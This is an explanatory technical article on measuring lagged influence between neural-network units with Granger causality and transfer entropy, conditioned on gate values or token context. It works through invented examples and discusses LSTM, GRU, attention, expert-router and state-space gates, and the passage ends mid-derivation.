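# Conditioning Granger causality and transfer entropy on gate values or token context in neural networks

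## Lagged influence, gates and token context

Granger causality and transfer entropy measure whether the past of one signal helps predict the next value of another. Granger causality comes from econometrics, where Clive Granger formalised an idea of Norbert Wiener's, and transfer entropy comes from physics. Neuroscientists apply both to recordings of brain activity. An artificial neural network provides similar data in a more convenient form, because an analyst can record exactly the number it computes for each unit at each token (a word or piece of a word). If the value of unit X at one token improves the forecast of unit Y's value at the next, X (the source) has a lagged influence on Y (the target). "Influence" here refers only to prediction.

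The lagged influence of X on Y can vary over time because many networks contain gates, which are values that the network computes and then uses to scale or select a signal. In a long short-term memory network (LSTM), gates between 0 and 1 multiply what the network stores and what it passes on. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, attention weights set how much each earlier position contributes to the present one. Some transformers also compute a routing score that picks which sub-network, or "expert", will process a token. When a gate is 0, X cannot influence Y along the gated path. The influence may also vary with token context, a category that the analyst assigns to a position from the text, such as part of speech or task type. The analyst can use a gate or a token context as the context variable, and either condition the estimate on it or split the estimate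 by it. The time steps that share one value or range of the context variable form a stratum.

### Two regressions and a log ratio

The usual computation of Granger causality fits two linear regressions to the same series. The restricted regression predicts the target from its own past, and the full regression adds the source's past:

Y(t+1) = a·Y(t) + e(t+1)

Y(t+1) = a′·Y(t) + b·X(t) + e′(t+1)

Granger causality is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the two residual variances:

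F(X→Y) = ln [ var(e) / var(e′) ]

If X adds nothing, the two variances are equal and F is 0. F cannot be negative, because an extra predictor never worsens a least-squares fit to the same data. If X cut the residual variance from 1.0 to 0.8, for example, F would be ln 1.25, or about 0.22. Applied work normally includes several lags of each variable. Elvira (2026) explains in *From Granger causality to causal structure in dynamical systems* that, in a correctly specified linear model, F is then above 0 exactly when at least one of the source's lags has a non-zero coefficient, so Granger causality can be tested with a standard significance test.

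When X and Y are correlated, Y(t) partly substitutes for X(t) in the restricted regression, and the coefficient a shifts to account for this. F therefore reflects only the part of X that Y's past cannot predict. Cattafesta, Dawson and Srivastava (2026), in *Correlation-induced suppression of Granger causality and Gaussian transfer entropy*, calculated the resulting loss for a two-variable linear system with one-way coupling. They compared the Granger measure, written as a relative increase in prediction error, with the target's actual response to a typical fluctuation of the source. The Granger measure is smaller than the response by a fraction equal to the squared correlation between the two variables, so a correlation of 0.6 reduces it by 36%.

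Conditioning on more variables can only widen that gap. In resting-state brain scans of ten people, Cattafesta and colleagues found that the Granger measure was 39.4% below the response computed from the fitted model when they conditioned on the target region alone, and 73.0% below it when they also conditioned on all the other regions. They used brain data and a linear model, but the algebra doesn't depend on the data coming from brains, so a small F between two strongly correlated units of a network is poor evidence that their connection is weak.

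### Transfer entropy

Schreiber, in *Measuring Information Transfer*, introduced a measure that needs no regression. Transfer entropy is the information that the source's past gives about the target's next value once the target's own past is known:

T(X→Y) = I(Y(t+1); X(t) | Y(t)) = H(Y(t+1) | Y(t)) − H(Y(t+1) | Y(t), X(t))

H is entropy, the average uncertainty about a variable, measured in bits if the logarithm has base 2 and in nats if it is natural. I is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. T is 0 when, given Y's past, X's past does not change the probabilities for Y's next value. The earlier standard was time-delayed mutual information, but Schreiber objected that it cannot separate information that two systems exchange from information that they share through a common history or input.

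Transfer entropy assumes no linear form, so it also covers dependence that a linear regression misses. *Generalized Measures of Information Transfer* (Williams and Beer, 2011) gives a small example. The source is a fair coin tossed at every step. The target's next state copies the coin when its present state is 0 and takes the opposite value when its present state is 1. Neither the coin nor the target's present state alone carries any information about the target's next state, but together they determine it, so the transfer entropy is one bit. Linear Granger causality is 0, because both coefficients in the full regression are 0. The target's present state works as a kind of gate that reverses the sign of the link.

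Barnett, Barrett and Seth (2009) proved in *Granger causality and transfer entropy are equivalent for Gaussian variables* that when all the processes are jointly Gaussian, Granger causality F is twice the transfer entropy T, measured in nats. The invented F of 0.22 thus corresponds to 0.11 nats, or 0.16 bits.

Outside the Gaussian case, either measure can be positive while the other is 0. In the coin example, T is positive and F is 0. The reverse happens if X(t) always equals the square of Y(t) and Y(t+1) depends on that square. X then adds nothing to the information in Y's past, so T is 0, but a linear regression cannot compute the square from Y, so including X improves its prediction and F is positive. Barnett and colleagues cite a result that non-zero Granger causality implies non-zero transfer entropy. This holds for the best possible predictor but not for a linear one, which matters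 for networks built out of nonlinear functions.

### Conditional forms and strata

Both measures extend to a third variable Z. For Granger causality the analyst adds Z's past to both regressions, and for transfer entropy Z joins the conditions:

T(X→Y | Z) = I(Y(t+1); X(t) | Y(t), Z(t))

The original purpose of conditioning was to remove the influence of a common driver. Elvira gives the example of respiration, which drives both heart rate and blood pressure. A test on only heart rate and blood pressure may therefore show a link between them, although in the example neither affects the other. An analyst who has recorded respiration can condition on it to remove the false link.

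When the third variable is a discrete context variable C, the conditional transfer entropy has a simple structure. A conditional entropy is by definition an average over the values of its condition, so H(Y(t+1) | Y(t), C(t)) is the sum over c of p(c) times H(Y(t+1) | Y(t), C(t) = c). The same holds for the entropy that also includes X(t). Subtracting the second from the first gives

T(X→Y | C) = Σ p(c) · T(X→Y | C = c)

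with the sum running over the values c. The conditional transfer entropy is the average of the values in the strata, each weighted by its share of the time steps. No stratum can have a negative value, so a conditional value of 0 means 0 in every stratum that occurs. A positive value leaves open where the influence is.

Take an invented gate g that is 0 or 1 with equal chance, and let Y(t+1) = g(t)·X(t) + noise, with X and the noise both Gaussian, of variance 1, and drawn afresh at each step. In the open stratum, knowledge of X cuts the variance of Y from 2 to 1, which is worth 0.5 bits. In the closed stratum it is worth nothing. The conditional transfer entropy is 0.25 bits, and a constant link of moderate strength could produce the same figure. (The identity says nothing about the pooled estimate, which leaves C out altogether and can lie above or below this average.)

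Adding g to both Granger regressions as a linear predictor does not separate the open steps from the closed ones. In the invented case, the regression gives a single slope of 0.5 for X and a single F of ln(1.5/1.25), about 0.18, for all steps. Barnett and colleagues note that when variables are jointly Gaussian, the covariance that remains after conditioning does not depend on the value of the conditioning variable. A model that treats the gate and the units as jointly Gaussian therefore implies equal influence in every stratum. An analyst who suspects that a gate opens and closes a link has to fit the regressions separately in each stratum or include the product g·X as a predictor.

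Williams and Beer reanalysed a recording of a sleeping patient with apnoea in which Schreiber had found more transfer entropy from heart rate to breathing than in the other direction. They plotted the transfer from heart to breath separately for each value of chest volume, the target's own state. The transfer was largest when chest volume was low, had a smaller peak when chest volume was high, and nearly vanished around the mean.

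*Local Granger Causality* (2020) divides Granger causality more finely, giving an exact value for each time point of a Gaussian process. The average of these values is ordinary Granger causality. *Observational causality by states and interaction type for scientific discovery* (2025) similarly breaks conditional transfer entropy into contributions from each joint state of the variables.

### Time as token position and time as depth

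Granger causality and transfer entropy both require time series. In a recurrent network, such as an LSTM, token position is the obvious time axis. The network processes the text one token at a time and computes each new hidden state from the current token and the previous hidden state. Each unit has one value per token, and recurrent weights directly connect the values at step t to those at step t+1.

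A transformer has no such connection. Krishnamurthy (2026), in *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention*, writes the state of a layer at position t as a function of the states of the layer below at positions up to t. Two directions could therefore count as time. Jaca, Török and Benedek (2026), in *Chaos in reason*, call a path "horizontal" if it follows one layer from token to token, and "vertical" if it follows one token up through the layers. The vertical path has only as many steps as layers, and each step applies different weights, so a regression with one set of coefficients for all steps fits it badly. An analyst interested in depth would do better to estimate each pair of layers separately, over many tokens.

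Token position is the more natural time axis, so t denotes token position from here on, and the layer becomes part of a unit's label. *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models* (2026) uses this axis, recording one number per attention head, or per layer, at each step of generation. It then applies an information decomposition related to transfer entropy to these series, with a lag of one step and a Gaussian estimator.

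The equations also restrict how one position can affect another, because attention is the only operation in a transformer layer that combines positions. Suppose that X is in layer 5. At position t+1, layer 6 can take in X's value from position t through attention, and the layers above can receive it from there. Layer 5 cannot, because its input comes from layer 4. When the model generates its own text, X at position t also affects the probabilities of the next token, and the sampled token becomes the input at t+1, where it reaches every layer, including layer 5. So if the text is fixed in advance, a positive estimate between two units in the same layer, beyond estimation error, must come from something they share rather than from a signal that passed from one to the other.

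### Where the variation comes from

Measuring variance or entropy requires a quantity that varies, and the source of variation is less obvious in a trained network than in a brain. The weights are fixed, and Jaca and colleagues describe the forward pass, the computation from input to output, as a deterministic update. In ordinary use, the random step is drawing the next token from the model's output probabilities. Without that draw, the same text produces the same activations on every run, apart from small floating-point differences.

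All the variation that the measures use therefore comes from the inputs. The analyst runs the network over many texts and computes var(e) across the positions in them, so F and T depend on both the network and the corpus. The same two units may show a strong link on computer code and none on recipes, even with the same weights.

Because the network has hardly any internal noise, the residual in the full regression comes from what the regression omits or misdescribes, including the new token, the other units (often thousands), and any nonlinear effects. If the full set of predictors predicted Y(t+1) exactly and the restricted set did not, the full regression's residual variance would be 0 and F would be infinite. Similarly, Schreiber pointed out that transfer entropy between deterministically coupled continuous variables grows without limit as the resolution becomes finer.

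At the other extreme, conditioning on the entire text up to position t+1 would make every activation a constant, so T would be 0 for every pair of units. A useful estimate therefore has to leave part of the input unspecified. But the input drives all the units, so the unspecified part can be a hidden common cause, as unrecorded respiration was for heart rate and blood pressure.

### Colliders

Conditioning removes the false link in the respiration example because respiration is a common cause, but conditioning on a common effect can create a false link. Suppose a car fails to start whenever its battery is flat or its tank is empty, and only then, and each fault occurs independently on 10% of mornings. Among the mornings when the car fails to start, the two faults are strongly dependent, because a full tank means the battery must be flat, while an empty tank leaves the chance of a flat battery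 at 10%.

A variable with two causes, like the failure to start, is a collider. Gates raise this problem because the network computes them from its own activations, possibly including the units under study. Williams and Beer describe the same two effects in terms of information. Conditioning removes the information two variables share and adds the information they provide only in combination.

### Prediction and intervention

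Granger causality and transfer entropy do not measure the effect of changing the source, even when they are estimated perfectly. Lizier and Prokopenko (2008), in *Differentiating information transfer and causal effect*, distinguish knowing the source's state from changing it. They measured both information transfer and causal effect in a cellular automaton, a row of two-state cells in which each cell updates by a fixed rule from its own state and those of its two neighbours. Under one rule, transfer entropy from the left-hand neighbour averaged 0.080 bits, or 0.193 bits when they conditioned on the other neighbour. A measure based on setting the left-hand neighbour's state gave 0.523 bits.

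The gap is clearest when the cells repeat a pattern. A cell's own past then predicts its future almost completely, so the neighbour adds no information, even though forcing the neighbour into a different state would change the cell. Like the automaton, a trained network is deterministic, so transfer entropy could also miss the influence of inputs on a unit that follows a regular pattern in the text.

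Errors in the other direction come from common drivers, as with respiration. Barnett and colleagues say that only perturbing a system identifies its physical causal structure unambiguously. *Forget BIT, It is All about TOKEN* (Bai, 2025) reports that Judea Pearl places Granger causality on the lowest rung of his "ladder of causation", which ranks association below intervention. Economists can seldom perturb the systems they study, but an analyst with access to a network's activations can overwrite X at one position, run the network again and see whether Y changes.

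## Deciding whether a pooled estimate is enough

The simplest way to apply either measure to a network is to pool all the time steps and ignore context. This pooled estimate uses all the data and doesn't require choosing a context variable. But it can greatly understate a link, be zero when a link exists, or be positive when no context contains a link. The three invented cases below show these errors using exact calculations, so none of the errors come from estimation noise. In each case, the context C(t) takes one of two values with equal probability, independently at every step. The target's past is then useless for predicting its next value, so transfer entropy reduces to I(Y(t+1); X(t)).

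### A gate that opens and closes

Let the source X and the gate C be independent fair bits. The target copies X when the gate is open (C = 1) and is a fresh coin toss when it is closed (C = 0). Source and target agree on every open step and on half of the closed ones, or 75% of steps overall. The pooled transfer entropy is therefore 1 bit minus the entropy of a binary variable with 75:25 probabilities, or 1 − 0.811 = 0.189 bits. The transfer entropy is 1 bit on open steps and 0 bits on closed steps, so the conditional average is 0.5 bits.

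The pooled figure is lower because someone who sees X but not C can't tell when X is informative. The proportional loss grows as the gate opens less often. If it opens on 10% of steps, the conditional average is 0.1 bits and the pooled value is 0.007 bits.

Østergaard and Shahsavari Boubakani (2022), in *Synergy and Redundancy Dominated Effects in Time Series via Transfer Entropy Decompositions*, proved a closely related result, in which the choice of conditioning variable determines whether conditioning raises or lowers the information between source and output. The output is 1 only if both the source and a fair gate bit are 1. Conditioning on the gate bit raises the information to half the source's entropy. Conditioning instead on a second output, which a separate gate makes from the same source, lowers it. For a fair source bit, the information is 0.311 bits with no conditioning, 0.5 bits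 given the gate bit and 0.238 bits given the second output.

### A context that reverses the link

If the target is X XOR C, it copies X when C is 0 and inverts X when C is 1. The transfer entropy is 1 bit within each stratum, but the pooled value is 0 because source and target agree on exactly half of all steps.

*Information Flows?* (James, Barnett and Crutchfield, 2015) uses this system to argue that transfer entropy can underestimate influence. It compares the system with a two-series version in which the target's own previous state reverses the link, as in Williams and Beer's coin example. Ordinary transfer entropy is 1 bit in that version because it conditions on the target's past. A pooled estimate therefore detects the link when the target's own previous state reverses it, but misses it when a third unit does.

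The two contexts cancel exactly only when they are equally common. If C is 1 on 30% of steps, the pooled value rises to 0.119 bits, and at 10% it rises to 0.531 bits, although the strength of the link within each context doesn't change. A change in the mix of text can therefore look like a change in the network.

*Higher order definition of causality by optimally conditioned transfer entropy* (2024) notes that the usual algorithms for inferring networks begin with single predictors and may stop before they reach a dependence that appears only when predictors are combined. Similarly, screening pairs of units by their pooled values, and splitting by context only the pairs that pass, would discard an XOR link at the first step.

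### A context that moves both units

Suppose that two units are both more active on computer code than on prose, and that neither affects the other. Let C be +1 for code and −1 for prose, with

X(t) = C(t) + u(t)

Y(t+1) = C(t) + v(t+1)

where u and v are independent noise of variance 1. Both units then have variance 2 and their covariance is 1, so the pooled correlation is 0.5. Adding X to the regression cuts the residual variance from 2 to 1.5, and F is ln(2/1.5), or 0.288. Within code, or within prose, X and Y are independent and F is 0.

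Real text doesn't switch between code and prose at every token. If C stays constant from one step to the next, Y(t) also carries information about the context. With one lag of each unit, F then falls to ln(1.5/1.333), about 0.118. More lags shrink this false value further, but no finite number of lags removes it.

The gate that opens and closes gives the same pooled Granger value, F = 0.288, if its bits take the values −1 and +1, because source and target then have a correlation of 0.5. The pooled value therefore can't distinguish this system, which has a perfect link half the time, from the other, which never has a link.

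### What conditioning removes and adds

Conditioning on C raises the estimate for the gate and for XOR, and wipes it out for the shifted means. Williams and Beer account for both directions with partial information decomposition, which divides the information that two variables give about a third into four parts. With X and C as predictors of the target, each may contribute unique information that the other lacks. Redundant information is available from either alone, and synergistic information only from both together. When the target's own past is uninformative, as in the three cases,

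I(Y(t+1); X(t)) = unique to X + redundant

I(Y(t+1); X(t) | C(t)) = unique to X + synergistic

Conditioning removes the redundant part and adds the synergistic part. James and colleagues conclude that a conditional value is not what remains of a link after subtracting the influence of C. In the XOR case all the information is synergistic, while for the shifted means the pooled value is entirely redundant. The copying gate has no redundant part, since C alone carries no information about the target, so its conditional average of 0.5 bits consists of 0.189 unique and 0.311 synergistic bits. One can conclude little from equal pooled and conditional values, because redundancy and synergy of the same size cancel.

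The chain rule for mutual information gives the difference in a form that an analyst can partly check:

T(X→Y | C) − T(X→Y) = I(X(t); C(t) | Y(t), Y(t+1)) − I(X(t); C(t) | Y(t))

The last term is 0 if, for a given value of Y(t), the source has the same distribution in every context, and the pooled transfer entropy then cannot exceed the conditional average. An overestimate like the one for code and prose therefore requires a source whose activity differs between contexts, which a histogram of X in each stratum would show.

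Conditioning can raise transfer entropy even when there is no gate. Let Y(t+1) = X(t) + Z(t) + noise, where the three terms on the right are independent Gaussians with variance 1. The pooled transfer entropy from X to Y is 0.29 bits. Conditioning on Z raises it to 0.5 bits by removing a source of uncertainty, although X has a slope of 1 at every value of Z. *Exploration of synergistic and redundant information sharing* (2014) treats such linear Gaussian systems in general and rejects the assumption that conditional transfer entropy is always smaller than pooled transfer entropy. The technical term "synergy" therefore covers more than context dependence.

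The timing of the conditioning variable also matters. Østergaard and Shahsavari Boubakani constructed a class of systems in which conditioning on the latest value of an outside series raises the transfer entropy between two other series, while conditioning on its older values lowers it. Conditioning on a gate value from the wrong token could therefore shift an estimate in the wrong direction.

Observation alone cannot always determine which source drives a target. Williams and Beer describe a target that copies one of two perfectly synchronised sources, which makes the transfer wholly redundant. An analyst would face the same problem if a gate always moved with the source.

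### State-independent and state-dependent transfer

The target's present state can serve as C. Ordinary transfer entropy already conditions on that state, so it is the sum of a unique and a synergistic part. Williams and Beer call the unique part state-independent transfer entropy, which is the source's influence regardless of the target's state. The synergistic part is state-dependent transfer entropy, which is the influence that the source has only in combination with particular target states. They relate the two parts to control theory, where a controller that can steer a system perfectly without measuring its state needs only state-independent transfer.

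Their coin example is the d = 1 case of a family with a coupling parameter d between 0 and 1. A target in state 0 always copies the coin, while a target in state 1 inverts it with probability d and otherwise copies it. The single bit of transfer is all state-dependent at d = 1 and all state-independent at d = 0, where the target always copies. At d = 0.5, a target in state 1 ignores the coin. This is the copying gate again, with the target as its own gate, and it gives the same 0.189 bits of state-independent and 0.311 bits of state-dependent transfer.

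Williams and Beer found that state-independent transfer between heart and breath was consistent with zero in both directions in the recording of the patient with apnoea. Time-delayed mutual information, the older standard, includes unique and redundant information but not synergistic information. Williams and Beer conclude that for these signals, time-delayed mutual information measured only shared history or input, while transfer entropy measured only state-dependent influence. The two measures did not overlap here, although earlier work had compared them as competing estimates of the same quantity.

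Even a correct division of influence into unique, redundant and synergistic parts is an average over states. *Observational causality by states and interaction type for scientific discovery* presents two simulated systems in which these averages are similar. In one, the source drives the target only when the source is positive. In the other, the direction of influence depends on the value that the target takes. A version of conditional transfer entropy split by state failed to recover either pattern, which the paper attributes to merging the different kinds of influence into one number. The two systems were designed to have similar averages, so they show that averages can hide such differences but not how often this happens.

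### The dispute over redundancy

Shannon's theory determines the sums in the equations above but not the four individual parts, so finding the parts also requires a definition of redundancy. For each possible value of the target, Williams and Beer calculated how much information each predictor gives about that value and kept the smaller amount. They then averaged these amounts over the target's values and called the result I_min.

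Harder, Salge and Polani (2012), in *A Bivariate Measure of Redundant Information*, objected to I_min with a simple case in which two independent fair bits are the predictors and the target is the pair of them. Each bit provides different information about the target, so one would expect no redundancy, yet I_min gives 1 bit because it compares only the amounts of information, not what the information is about. Harder and colleagues propose that when a target copies its two predictors, the redundancy should equal the mutual information between them, which is 0 here. Their measure, I_red, meets this condition. It counts a prediction from one variable as shared only to the extent that mixtures of the other variable's predictions can reproduce it.

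I_min and I_red agree for the binary example with coupling d because the target's present state alone carries no information about its next state, so the redundancy must be 0. They disagree completely in a second system, where the target consists of one bit that never changes and another that copies the source at every step. The whole bit of transfer is state-dependent under I_min and state-independent under I_red. The I_red result seems to be the better description, since the copying doesn't depend on anything else. Without the idle bit, I_min gives the same result. An analyst who uses I_min and treats several units of a network as one joint target could therefore make a constant link appear state-dependent by including an unrelated unit.

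I_red also gives odd results. If the copying bit takes the source's value with probability d and otherwise keeps its old value, state-independent transfer is zero under both measures until d exceeds 0.5. Harder and colleagues explain that a random choice between two independent inputs creates redundancy about the output.

The dispute remains open. In *The mathematical landscape of partial information decomposition*, Liardi, Down and colleagues (2026) count at least 19 approaches. They report no consensus and note that some of the properties people want from a redundancy measure contradict one another. *Novel Inconsistency Results for Partial Information Decomposition* (2025) proves that three such properties cannot hold together, even though each extends a basic property of classical information theory.

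The heart-breath finding also depends on I_min. Harder and colleagues observed that I_min tends to give more redundancy than their measure, and excess redundancy causes state-independent transfer to be counted as state-dependent. The plot of transfer against chest volume is safer evidence because it needs no definition of redundancy. Pooled estimates, stratum values and the difference between them also need none. *Disentangling high order effects in the transfer entropy* (2024) uses quantities of this kind. It searches for the sets of conditioning variables that make the transfer entropy between two units largest and smallest, and counts an increase over the pairwise value as the synergistic contribution.

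### Attention heads that depend on other heads

The evidence so far comes from toy systems and physiology. Intervention experiments provide evidence for language models, though not about lagged influence. In *Causal Head Gating*, Nam, Conklin and colleagues (2025) studied attention heads, the units within a transformer layer that each compute their own attention weights. They multiplied each head's output by an adjustable number between 0 and 1, froze the model, and tuned these numbers to improve next-token prediction on a task. They then tuned twice more from that result, first with a slight push towards 1 and then with one towards 0. A head that stays near 1 both times facilitates the task, one that stays near 0 interferes with it, and one that follows the push is irrelevant. When they switched heads off one after another, performance changed as expected from these labels.

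Nam and colleagues repeated the procedure with ten random seeds on four Llama 3 models of 1 to 8 billion parameters. On syntax tasks, between 68% and 73% of heads were facilitating in at least one seed, but at most 1.5% were in all ten. Results were more stable on mathematics tasks, where 74% to 81% of heads were facilitating in at least one seed and 18% to 38% in all ten. They infer that a model contains many small sets of heads that each suffice for a task, and that a head's role depends on which other heads are active. For example, if either of two heads can do a job, switching one off hurts performance only when the other is also off.

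The form of the prompt also mattered. Nam and colleagues fitted masks on five word tasks to preserve performance when the prompt gave examples and destroy it when the prompt gave an instruction, then tested them on a sixth task, forming plurals. Accuracy fell only from 98% to 92% with examples, but from 98% to 0% with an instruction. A mask fitted for the reverse effect was less selective, cutting accuracy to 0% with examples but also to 21% with an instruction.

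The network never computes these fitted masks, so they are not its own gates. Each mask has the same value for every token of a task, whereas an attention weight changes from token to token. The masks also measure a head's effect on the final output, not on another head. Some of the variation between seeds may come from the fitting, and Nam and colleagues recommend fitting the masks several times. Their results make it plausible that a single pooled number is a poor description of a head, but they do not show whether splitting by attention weight would be better.

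### Signs that pooling hides something

A regression can test for context dependence directly. The analyst predicts Y(t+1) from Y's own past, X and C, with and without the interaction term C·X, and compares the two fits' prediction errors on held-out text. For the invented cases, with the bits of X and Y coded as −1 and +1, the remaining variance of Y(t+1) is as follows.

| Case | No predictor | X | X and C | X, C and C·X |
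|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gate that opens and closes | 1 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| Context that reverses the link | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Context that moves both units | 2 | 1.5 | 1 | 1 |

If adding the product of X and C improves the model, the slope of X differs between contexts. For code and prose, the product adds nothing. Adding C alone improves the model and reduces the coefficient of X to 0, which suggests a common driver.

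The errors of the pooled regression can also hint that the effect depends on context. For the gate that opens and closes, their variance is 0.25 on open steps and 1.25 on closed ones. A context that only makes the target noisier would produce a similar difference, so unequal variance is a reason to run the interaction test but can't replace it. The same is true of a pooled estimate that shifts when the analyst changes the proportions of code and prose in the corpus.

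Comparing the sizes of the stratum values can miss a difference between strata. In the XOR case, both strata have a value of exactly 1 bit, and only the sign of the slope distinguishes them.

The interaction test can give both false negatives and false positives. A product term with a continuous gate value C misses a link that is strongest at middle values of C and weak at both ends. It also misses a source that changes the spread of the target without changing its mean. Conversely, if the effect of X on Y is curved and C tends to be high when X is high, the product term can improve prediction even though C gates nothing. A gate that the network computes from X and Y needs particular caution, because splitting the data by it can create a link between them.

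Whether a pooled estimate is enough depends on the question. For someone who will never observe C, 0.189 bits is the right answer for the gate that opens and closes, because X alone provides no more information than that. For a claim about how the network works, a pooled estimate is adequate if adding C leaves the coefficient of X unchanged and adding the product of X and C does not improve predictions on held-out text. This check covers only the context variable that the analyst tried. In the XOR case, a test with any variable unrelated to C would find no interaction and leave the pooled value at 0.

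## Choosing the gate or token category to condition on

A large network offers thousands of possible context variables. Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, tested a design in which every layer computes 4,096 gate values for each token. Four questions narrow the choice:

- What does the network compute the variable from, and are the source and target among those inputs?
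- At which token does it compute the variable?
- Does the variable scale the link under study, or does it merely vary along with it?
- How finely should the analyst divide it?

The first three questions can be answered from the network's own equations. There is little practical experience to add, because no published study appears to have conditioned Granger causality or transfer entropy between a trained network's units on the network's own gates. *Learning in Convolutional Neural Networks Accelerated by Transfer Entropy* (2024) comes fairly close, but it measures transfer entropy between the layers of a feedforward network to adjust training and doesn't condition on gates.

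### LSTM and GRU gates

Each unit of an LSTM has a memory cell c, an output y and three gates. Greff, Srivastava and colleagues (2015), in *LSTM*, give the standard equations, which for unit k amount to

i_k(t+1) = σ( u_k(t+1) + Σ_j R_kj·y_j(t) + p_k·c_k(t) )

c_k(t+1) = i_k(t+1)·a_k(t+1) + f_k(t+1)·c_k(t)

y_k(t+1) = o_k(t+1)·tanh(c_k(t+1))

The sigmoid function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1. u_k is the contribution of the new token plus a constant, and a_k is the candidate content, which the network computes from the new token and all the previous outputs. The forget gate f and the output gate o have the same form as the input gate i, but with their own weights. Some versions omit the term p_k·c_k(t), a "peephole" from the cell to the gate.

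Suppose the source is the output y_j and the target is the cell c_k. The source enters the cell through a_k, which the input gate multiplies, so i_k(t+1) is the natural variable to condition on. Splitting on i_k(t) would group the steps by the gate's value one transition earlier. The forget gate scales the target's own past, so it mainly affects how well the restricted regression predicts.

However, y_j(t) is also an input to all three gates, as is the target unit's previous output y_k(t). The input gate is therefore an endogenous context variable, meaning that the units under study affect it. A source can also influence the target while the input gate is closed. If the source raises the forget gate, it changes how much the cell retains even when i_k is 0, so a positive estimate in the closed stratum may reflect real influence.

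The output gate is a worse choice for this target. With peepholes, it takes as input the current cell value c_k(t+1), which the analyst wants to predict, so splitting on the gate would sort the time steps by their outcome.

A gated recurrent unit (GRU) merges cell and output into one state h and has two gates. In the form that Baan, Leible and colleagues (2019), in *On the Realization of Compositionality in Neural Networks*, use,

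h_k(t+1) = (1 − z_k(t+1))·h_k(t) + z_k(t+1)·a_k(t+1)

a_k(t+1) = tanh( u_k(t+1) + Σ_j V_kj·r_j(t+1)·h_j(t) )

The update gate z_k belongs to the target and the reset gate r_j to the source. The direct path from h_j to h_k passes through both, so their product r_j(t+1)·z_k(t+1) controls it. Splitting on z_k alone mixes steps where the source's reset gate was open with steps where it was closed. The network computes both gates from the new token and the whole previous state, which includes the previous values of the source and target.

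Papers define the update gate in opposite ways. *Learning Phrase Representations using RNN Encoder-Decoder for Statistical Machine Translation* (2014), which proposed the unit, says the update gate controls how much of the previous state carries over. *Overcoming the Curse of Sentence Length for Neural Machine Translation* (2014) multiplies the old state by z and the new content by 1 − z, the reverse of the equation above. An analyst who doesn't check the code may therefore swap the "open" and "closed" labels.

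### Attention weights and gates on attention

For a transformer, let the source X be in the input to some layer and the target Y in that layer's output, with the text fixed in advance. Each attention head computes a query from the state at position t+1 and a key from the state at every position s up to t+1. In the equations that Qiu and colleagues set out, the weights and the head's output are

α(t+1, s) = exp( q(t+1)·k(s)/√d ) / Σ_s′ exp( q(t+1)·k(s′)/√d )

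output(t+1) = Σ_s α(t+1, s)·M·x(s)

where x(s) is the state at position s, d is the length of a query and M is a fixed matrix. For given weights, the output is linear in the earlier states, and α(t+1, t) multiplies the contribution of X(t). No other gate is so close to being the slope that a regression estimates.

It is still endogenous, because X(t) helps determine the key k(t). The weights also sum to 1, so the weight on position t falls whenever another position matches the query better, regardless of X. Each head has its own weights and its own M. The larger model that Qiu and colleagues trained has 32 heads per layer, so one head's weight controls only one of the parallel paths.

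Much of the variation in an attention weight may have little to do with the link. Many heads give most of their attention to the first token regardless of its content, a pattern called an attention sink. Qiu and colleagues found that the first token in the ungated model received 46.7% of attention on average and 83% in one layer. In such a head, the weight on the preceding token depends partly on how much attention the first token receives.

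Qiu and colleagues compared more than 30 variants of gated attention. The most effective one multiplies each head's output by a sigmoid of the current token's normalised state:

gated output(t+1) = σ( G·x(t+1) )·output(t+1)

where G is a learned matrix. This gate scales everything that the head has gathered, so it controls the link from X(t) only jointly with α(t+1, t). But its inputs are more favourable. With fixed text, X(t) cannot reach another position within its own layer, so it has no effect on x(t+1) or on the gate. The two do share causes in the layers below. If X is two or more layers below the gate's layer, attention in between can carry it to position t+1, and it becomes an indirect input.

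A second variant in the same experiments places the gate before attention, on each position's value. The network computes this gate from the state at position t, so X(t) is one of its inputs.

Output gates still appear in 2026 designs. *Small Initialization Matters for Large Language Models* (2026) uses one sigmoid gate per head, computed from the normalised state before attention. *Motif 3* (2026) describes a model with a separate gate for every element of the heads' outputs, computed from the query latent, a compressed form of the current token's state. In both designs the gate depends only on position t+1, as in the version Qiu and colleagues preferred.

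In another recent design, some models add exp(b), where b is a learned number, to the denominator of the attention weights, so that the weights can sum to less than 1. *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?* (2026) proves that this is equivalent to multiplying ordinary attention by the gate σ(L − b), where L is the logarithm of the sum of the exponentials of all the attention scores. This gate multiplies the same head output as the previous design's gate, but its inputs include the source, because X(t) contributes to one of the attention scores.

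### Feed-forward gates, expert routers and selective state spaces

After attention, each transformer layer applies a feed-forward network to every position separately. *Multi-Head Low-Rank Attention* (2026) gives a gated form of this network, which multiplies σ(W1·x′) by W2·x′, where x′ is the normalised state after attention. The network cannot move X(t) to position t+1, but it can scale what attention has already brought there. Both factors are computed from x′, so whenever the source is part of the gated signal, it is also an input to the gate. Qiu and colleagues note that a version called SwiGLU is standard in many open-source language models. Its gate function, x·σ(x), has no upper limit and can fall slightly below 0, so no natural value counts as fully open.

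An expert router usually multiplies the state after attention by a learned matrix, converts the results to scores that sum to 1, and runs the experts with the highest scores. It therefore has the same inputs as a feed-forward gate. The 15-billion-parameter models in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models* select 8 of 128 experts for each token. Because this choice is discrete, the analyst doesn't need to choose a threshold. But each layer has about 1.4 trillion possible sets of 8 experts, so it is more realistic to split tokens by whether one particular expert is active. If the router uses all the experts equally, each one is active for 6.25% of tokens.

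Selective state-space models carry a recurrent state from token to token, like an LSTM, but compute their gates differently. *Mamba* (2023) shows that in the simplest case the recurrence becomes

g(t) = σ( linear function of x(t) )

h(t) = (1 − g(t))·h(t−1) + g(t)·x(t)

The second line is the GRU's update with x(t) as the new content. Unlike a GRU's gate, the gate in the first line depends on the layer's input x(t) but not on the layer's own recurrent state h(t−1).

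The full version replaces g with a step size Δ, where a large Δ overwrites the state and a small one preserves it, and adds input-dependent vectors B for writing to the state and C for reading from it. *An Exact Instrument for State Usage in Selective State-Space Models* (2026) writes the layer out with a diagonal state matrix, which means that each element of the state carries over only to itself. Two state elements in the same layer thus have no direct lagged link. For the path from a channel's input at t to its output at t+1, these equations imply the coefficient

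gate(t+1) · Σ_i C_i(t+1) · exp(Δ(t+1)·A_i) · Δ(t)·B_i(t)

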